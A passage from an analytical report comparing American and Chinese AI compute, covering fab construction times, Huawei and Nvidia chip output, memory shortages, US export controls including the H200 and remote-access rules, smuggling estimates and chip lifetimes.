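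SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's until 2030, because TSMC will keep moving to new generations while SMIC's next process is only about 20 percent denser.

### How long a new fab takes

A modern fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, according to Semiconductor Digest. It can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to pipes and cables.

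VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs. Between 2010 and 2020 the average was 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States, including the delivery and installation of machines but not permits. According to figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, permits and design take 6 months in Taiwan and 14 in the United States, and construction then takes 13 and 24 months. Exyte gives no figure for China, but Semiconductor Digest puts China close behind Taiwan.

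VerWey's times are eight months longer than Exyte's construction times in Taiwan and six months longer in the United States. Much of that difference is probably time spent installing and testing the machines once the building is ready. This estimate is rough because the two sets of fabs are not the same.

After a fab starts production, it takes time to reach large volumes of good chips. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts". The table adds up the stages in months, using Exyte's figures for permits, VerWey's for construction and Wei's for the ramp-up.

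| Stage | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 6 | 6 (assumed equal to Taiwan) | 14 |
| Construction, delivery and installation of machines | 21 | 22 | 30 |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 | 12–24 | 12–24 |
| Total | 39–51 | 40–52 | 56–68 |

The totals are averages for companies that can buy the machines they want. Wei's ramp times are for the world's most experienced chip maker, so a Chinese fab with older tools would probably need longer. American projects can also take much longer. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

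A Chinese company that started a fab today would begin production after about 28 months and reach full output after 40 months at the earliest. In a one-year takeoff, the fab would still be under construction when the takeoff ended. In a two-year takeoff, a company that skipped permits could start its first wafers in month 22, but Epoch AI allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so the first chips would arrive in about month 27. A fab begun in response to a takeoff would therefore supply no AI chips in time in either case.

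China, however, is already expanding its chip production. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is building its own fabs and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If a takeoff begins in 2029, these fabs will already be running. An existing fab can also switch from phone processors to AI chips without new construction. The long lead times limit what a follower can add once a takeoff has begun, but they matter less if the follower has several years' warning.

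### How much Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip output from how much memory the company could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
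| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's 950 counts as about half an H100 and its 910C as about three quarters, so its 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and they are on average about a seventh as fast. Its total output is therefore under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

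The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75 percent of the resulting memory at first and 65 percent later, plus a small amount from another Chinese maker, XMC. On these assumptions, Huawei produces about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia produces nearly 100 million.

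The reason for the gap changes over those two years.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

As China's memory supply grows, Huawei's weak processors become the larger problem. The 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

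Assumptions more favorable to Huawei narrow the gap but don't close it. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. If China started 18 times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, and its 950DT may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

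The study compares two companies, so it leaves out part of each country's total. Other Chinese designers will get the HBM that Huawei does not, and Google and Amazon add to the American total. Epoch AI inferred its estimate of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. Smuggling accounts for only a small part of the 2026 total, so even a large error in the estimate would not change the result much.

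### Whether processors or memory hold China back

McGuire reached similar figures by a simpler method, multiplying the chip speeds in Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps by assumed production numbers. In the aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and its compute output is 5, 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's. In the median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and falls to about 1 percent by 2027, when Nvidia's best chip is 17 times as fast as Huawei's. McGuire wrote to oppose sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the aggressive case uses assumptions that favor Huawei. Epoch AI's count for 2026 lies between the two cases, though the two studies are only partly independent because they use the same roadmaps.

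Huawei's new chip for 2026 is slower than its old one, so McGuire suspects that SMIC is struggling to make good processors. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think SMIC can make enough good processors. They estimate that millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. They calculate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but that CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

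Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM fits that forecast well. But Patel and colleagues also expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory anyway, and a year after they made that judgment, half of the company's expected output for 2026 depends on this design. The chip handles the first stage of a request, reading the user's text, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

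If SMIC has spare capacity, better memory could raise China's output quickly. Even so, 5 million 910Cs would equal only about 3.8 million H100 equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's output in 2026.

### What could speed China up

CXMT has begun making HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa, citing Reuters' sources, reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that in tests CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, it would get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers. Mass production could start in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Epoch AI's forecast already assumes that Chinese yields will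 improve, so its conclusion would change only if they improved faster than it assumes.

The memory shortage is severe for now. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory costs rose. In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, so outside estimates may be missing part of the supply.

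A Chinese EUV machine would be a bigger change. In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers, working under fake names, had built a prototype in China with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Precision optics are the main obstacle, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*.

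In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the prototype's performance is far below what a fab needs and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, noted that China had announced a DUV machine years earlier, but there was still no word of its use in mass production.

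China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). SMIC is testing a Chinese DUV machine, but the machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Home-made DUV machines would make China less dependent on ASML but would not let SMIC print finer patterns. Even if the EUV prototype made working chips in 2030, a fab would need another year or two to ramp up, so large volumes before 2032 look unlikely.

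Huawei also plans to get around the limits of lithography by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers must work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. If 70 percent of phone dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies will. The first folded Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies.

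Huawei is most competitive in very large systems. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend 910Cs and has about 1.8 times the combined peak speed of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia B200s. A newer system connects 8,192 chips, though data must cross several shared network layers to reach distant chips. Such systems can help a developer do a large training run on weak chips, but they don't increase the number of chips. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia could build almost 300,000 racks. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

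China is short of chips, not electricity. Cheap and plentiful power makes it more practical to use inefficient chips such as Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which does less than half as much arithmetic per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 drew 1.2 kilowatts, as much as an Nvidia B300, together they would need 1.8 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI's data centers had at the end of 2025.

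AI could also speed up engineering, and it would help soonest with software, because programmers can test a change within hours. SemiAnalysis found that changing only the software made the same Nvidia rack almost five times as productive at serving a model. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, so capable AI programmers might get much more out of the chips China already has. Manufacturing would improve more slowly. If turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months, a two-year takeoff leaves time for only four or five full rounds of trial and error, however clever the engineers are, although they can test single steps faster. The leader could use the same methods with better models and machines.

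### The leader's own limits

American companies face the same lead times. TSMC is adding fabs for 3-nanometre chips that should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Even with these fabs, supply will probably stay tight for three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Nvidia is also short of memory and is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 gigabytes, down from the terabyte it first planned. In a short takeoff, neither side could do much beyond running its existing fabs.

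Electricity supply is a bigger problem for the United States than for China. The 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 would draw 7 gigawatts at 1.2 kilowatts each, before counting cooling and other equipment. That is nearly four times as much power as OpenAI's data centers had at the end of 2025. McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in electricity generation. If American companies cannot connect new data centers fast enough, some of their chips will sit unused, reducing their advantage.

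The American lead also depends on factories abroad. More than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis, and the two South Korean companies earn more than 80 percent of the world's HBM revenue. A war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off most of the new chips the American lead depends on, while SMIC could keep making chips. Replacement fabs in the United States would take about five years to reach full output, by the arithmetic above.

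## What export controls restrict and how much gets through

TSMC and the South Korean memory makers could sell far more to China than they do, and American export controls are the main obstacle. An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before they supply listed goods, technology or services to certain buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules for AI chips, which also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rules therefore apply to processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

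### What needs a licence

The controls are much tighter on some parts of the supply chain than on others.

| Item | Main rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | October 2022, October 2023 | Sales to China need a licence, and BIS judges H200 applications case by case |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Sales to China need a licence |
| Chip-making tools | October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 | The rules depend on the tool and on what the buyer's factory makes |
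| Remote use of chips abroad | November 2026 | Serving Chinese companies above a threshold needs a licence |
| Model weights | January 2025 | No specific control, because BIS withdrew the rule |

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a chip with a TPP above 1,600 needs a licence for China if it also exceeds a limit on performance density, which is roughly TPP per square millimetre. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so it fell outside this rule only because its performance density was low.

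Limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could freely import what it needs to make its own. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) therefore extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and revised those on chipmaking tools. Sellers of these tools have to know what the buyer's factory produces. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), a factory counts as "advanced" under the rule if it makes products such as logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Despite these controls, in October 2025 ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 scanner, an older DUV machine, to most Chinese buyers. The Institute for Progress wanted a ban because the scanner can help make both 7-nanometre processors and advanced memory.

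The control on model weights was the shortest-lived. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That threshold is about ten times what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro.

### From the first rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chip factories in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with them. A year later, BIS tightened the limits with two more rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) for chips and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) for chipmaking tools. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

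Policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and included the control on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had begun requiring licences for the H20, after China had bought almost $18 billion worth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts that it lifted this restriction in July, but Chinese regulators then restricted purchases themselves and legal sales did not resume. In November, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that had extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

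That month the administration also decided against selling China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best Blackwell. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200 instead, if the sellers paid a 25 percent export tax, according to *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse applications for such chips, but it now considers each one on its merits.

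The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and Huawei did not plan to match it before the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculated that a Chinese company could use H200s to build a training cluster as fast as an American one, but it would cost about 50 percent more. The H200's disadvantage in serving users ranged from almost nothing to a factor of five, depending on the work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* argues that the decision to export the H200 effectively ended a policy, in place since 2022, of keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

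It is unclear how many H200s have reached China legally. At the end of April 2026, more than three months after the new rule, Epoch AI still called the effect of the looser controls on legal shipments uncertain. Sales also depend on China's willingness to buy, as the H20 had shown. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate about the H200 in which one camp wants to buy the best foreign chips available to keep Chinese AI from falling further behind.

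### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not buy. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Since November 2023, anyone selling advanced chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a licence, and BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the subsidiary could still use the same chips in another company's data center in Malaysia. By Zakaria's count, there was more Chinese compute in rented data centers abroad than in all the chips from Chinese makers, which suggests that access through renting mattered a great deal.

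The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS announced the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Commerce relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual prior notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence."

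Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States, so a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs a licence then. BIS will review applications case by case.

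"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data center or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s or 200 of Nvidia's B300s add up to that total. DeepSeek's V3 run took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with the H100's arithmetic speed, so 760 H100s would need about five months to repeat it. They would need more than a year for V4 Pro, which took three times as many operations. Computing power below the threshold is therefore enough for useful experiments but not for a competitive frontier training run.

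Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of online shops and social networks see. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops AI models. Chips that select videos for TikTok can do other work, so limiting the exemption to recommender systems depends on the data center knowing what its customer is running.

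A separate provision targets physical diversion by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS now sees a higher than normal risk that someone will send them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. This provision therefore still allows Oracle to supply its own data centers in Malaysia without a licence, but Oracle would need one to send more chips for a large cluster there that trains ByteDance's models.

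The rule also addresses chips that foreign factories make to order. Chip makers and packagers already had to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-center chip unless someone showed otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways designers in restricted countries could overcome that presumption. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei illicitly had TSMC make 2.9 million processor dies through 2024, enough for about 1.1 million H100e if Huawei uses them all. This may have been the largest single leak in the controls, but estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips don't include it.

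Before any licence decisions, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects, according to reports that Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) collect in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis. Data-center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they rent abroad, the American advantage in computing power, measured by access, would rise from a little over five to one to about eight to one, on Zakaria's figures. That increase equals about two months of growth if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The actual change should be smaller, since BIS may grant licences and recommender systems are exempt. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United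 States and use them from abroad.

Congress is considering two further bills. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit legal authority over remote use, and the MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chip-making tools. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues still described both bills as on the way.

On October 16 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. The controls would not change either side's supply of chips, but they could slow the spread of unpublished Chinese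 methods to American developers.

### How many chips reach China without a licence

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts from indictments and press investigations involving chips that left the legal supply chain. Known cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for most of that total.

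- American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Epoch AI puts these at about 141,000 H100e. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the chips did.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e and allows for the possibility that none went to China.

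Few of the allegations have gone to trial, though the Hao Global case, which involved 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal. Epoch AI therefore lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central guess is that outsiders have detected a quarter of the diverted compute, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

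The second method estimates sales inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range |
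|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Zakaria | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The combined range is narrower than either of its parts because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which lets their errors cancel. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling reporters and investigators miss, and so could share an error. Epoch AI and Zakaria mostly agree on the number of chips, but Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than Zakaria assumed.

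If Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggled compute are used instead of Zakaria's, the United States has about 9, 7 or 5 times as much compute within its borders as China has. At 12-fold annual growth, the difference between the highest and lowest of these ratios amounts to less than three months of lead. Smuggling matters more to individual companies, since Epoch AI's median estimate is about as much compute as xAI was using at the end of 2025.

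Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Based on the power that Nvidia's servers draw, excluding cooling, that would be about 1.2 million H100e if the chips were all H200s and 1.8 million if they were all B300s. This is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, but both estimates can be right, because Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis also has data for 2026.

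The public evidence for the 1.5 gigawatts comes from trade statistics. China reports imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal trade could explain most of this gap, because China records where a product was made, Taiwan records where it is first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that entered China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines, and the price rose steeply in 2026.

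These prices are good evidence that the shipments contained AI chips, but they don't show whether a particular shipment had a licence, and some sales of H200s became legal in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 27,500 servers drawing 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore be based on earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of China's share could instead be too low, because it can miss smuggled chips.

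### How policy changes the ratio of new chips

The best-known estimates of what the controls achieve come from the Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls. Its model compares the compute that the United States and China would each add in 2026. American companies would design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, and Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. Three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China would stay in the United States, and the rest would go to its partners. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times China's 167,000.

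| Policy in 2026 | American-designed chips that go to China | US additions ÷ Chinese additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of all | 11.2–11.7 |
| B30A sales, conservative case | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3–4.0 |
| B30A sales, middle case | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7–2.4 |
| Sales by all American designers | Up to 45% of all | 0.9–1.6 |

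The lower figure in each range assumes that factories cannot make more chips, so each chip for China is one fewer for everyone else, while the higher figure assumes that factories raise output to meet the extra demand. The lower figures look more realistic because chip production limited new data centers in 2026. The tenfold ratio with smuggling that Alexander quoted is a rounded version of the second row.

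Smuggling has a large effect in this model because China makes so few chips itself. The model assumes that smuggled chips equal 4 percent of American output, or 276,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than China's entire assumed production. The Institute for Progress derived the 4 percent from a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's later median estimate for 2025 supports the assumption, at 480,000 H100e or about 3.5 percent of that year's American output. But Epoch's range runs from 1.4 to 9 percent. The 2026 ratio would be about 20 at the lowest of those rates and about 6 at the highest.

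Newer production estimates also lower the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, while the Institute for Progress assumed about 630,000 for all of China. If three quarters of Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e stay in the United States, the country will get about 20 times as much computing power from Nvidia as China gets from Huawei. If smugglers also take 4 percent of Nvidia's output to China, the ratio falls to just under 10.

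The Institute for Progress ran similar scenarios for unlimited H200 sales. The United States would add 1.3 to 4 times as much compute as China if American developers keep using 8-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips, and 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if they learn to use the chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic at scale. The institute assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on B30As but get 70 percent as much compute, and that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue.

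Licensed sales could be limited, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that several million H200-class chips would help China far more than a few hundred thousand. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if it could. The table adds different numbers of H200s to the scenario with 4 percent smuggling, assuming that factories can make them without cutting American supply.

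| H200s sold to China in 2026 | US additions ÷ Chinese additions |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| 300,000 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 7.3 |
| 2 million | 5.3 |

If both countries' total compute came to match these ratios, selling 2 million chips rather than none would shorten the lead by a little under four months, assuming 12-fold annual growth. Ending all Chinese rental of chips abroad would lengthen the lead by less than that.

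### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia earned 26 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, and it has lobbied to sell its chips there. The main argument for allowing sales is that any customer Nvidia loses goes to Huawei. Those sales would give Huawei money for research and many users who would improve its software, now one of its main weaknesses. Huawei could then compete with Nvidia in other countries, and the United States would lose the revenue and the ability to cut off supply later. If this is right, controls that widen the compute ratio today could narrow it in the long run.

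The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Huawei's output depends on memory and chip-making tools, so American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's. The institute also expects the Chinese government to guarantee Huawei a market whatever Nvidia sells, as it did when it discouraged purchases of the H20. China's shortage of AI chips and memory in 2026 supports the first point. The software argument is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek is preparing to train V5 on Ascend chips, and its engineers will probably improve Huawei's software. But Beijing had already pressed DeepSeek to work with Huawei while the company owned Nvidia chips, so more Nvidia sales probably would not have prevented DeepSeek's move to Ascend.

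Nvidia's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame the memory shortage and Huawei had chips to spare. Nvidia's sales would then take customers from Huawei, and each H200 sold would add less to China's total computing power.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes letting American companies sell chips up to the speed of the best ones that China makes in commercial quantities, so that they can compete with Huawei without passing on their latest advances. The H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32 percent more arithmetic speed and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The article also recommends that the government consider the relative compute advantage when it decides how many chips to allow. By the Institute for Progress' figures, with smuggling at 4 percent, the government could have licensed about 280,000 H200s in 2026 and kept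 a ten-to-one advantage in new compute, or about 2.2 million and kept a five-to-one advantage.

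## Chip lifetimes, stockpiles and the delay before controls take effect

When the US government refuses a licence, the buyer gets no new chips but keeps all those it already has. A country's compute stock changes each year as follows:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + new chips

An export ban reduces only a country's supply of new chips from abroad. How fast the country then falls behind depends on how soon its old chips go out of service and how fast its rival's stock grows.

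### Three meanings of depreciation

An AI chip depreciates when it breaks, falls behind newer chips in cost per operation, or loses value in its owner's accounts. Only breakage directly reduces how much computing the owner can do.

Few chips fail permanently. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year. These rates are based on only six replacements, and the chips were busy about half the time or less, so a company that uses its chips more heavily might lose more.

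Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives a much higher failure rate of 9 percent a year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces this figure to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart clears most memory errors.

Interruptions waste computing time without reducing the number of chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes and can take 10 minutes to restart, so the chips train for only 44 percent of the time. Restarting only the affected group of chips raised that share to 80 percent.

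Repairs are a bigger worry for smuggled chips, which Nvidia does not service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. Without any repairs, 22 to 46 percent of the fleet would be out of action after a year. That is a worst case, since Chinese engineers can presumably fix many faults themselves, but smuggled chips probably go out of service faster than Delta's.

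Most chips last well beyond three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the common claim that they last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google employee, probably speaking in a paid interview. On Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95 percent of the chips in the best-cooled positions survived three years. Across the whole machine, 22 percent of 19,319 chips eventually had one of the two main kinds of failure, according to the data in *SSH-Net* (2026). Cloud companies have kept several Nvidia models in service until seven to nine years after launch, and Zeoli notes that they retired them for reasons other than failure.

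Chips become outdated before they wear out. The speed of Nvidia's data-center chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices have doubled every 5 years and their power use every 15, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At those rates, a new chip does about four times as much work per dollar of purchase price as one from four years earlier, and nearly six times as much per unit of energy.

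An owner who is short of electricity may therefore replace working chips. Otherwise, an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and the chip still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour six years after its launch. A country under a ban has even less reason to scrap old chips because it cannot buy the new ones, and China has plenty of electricity.

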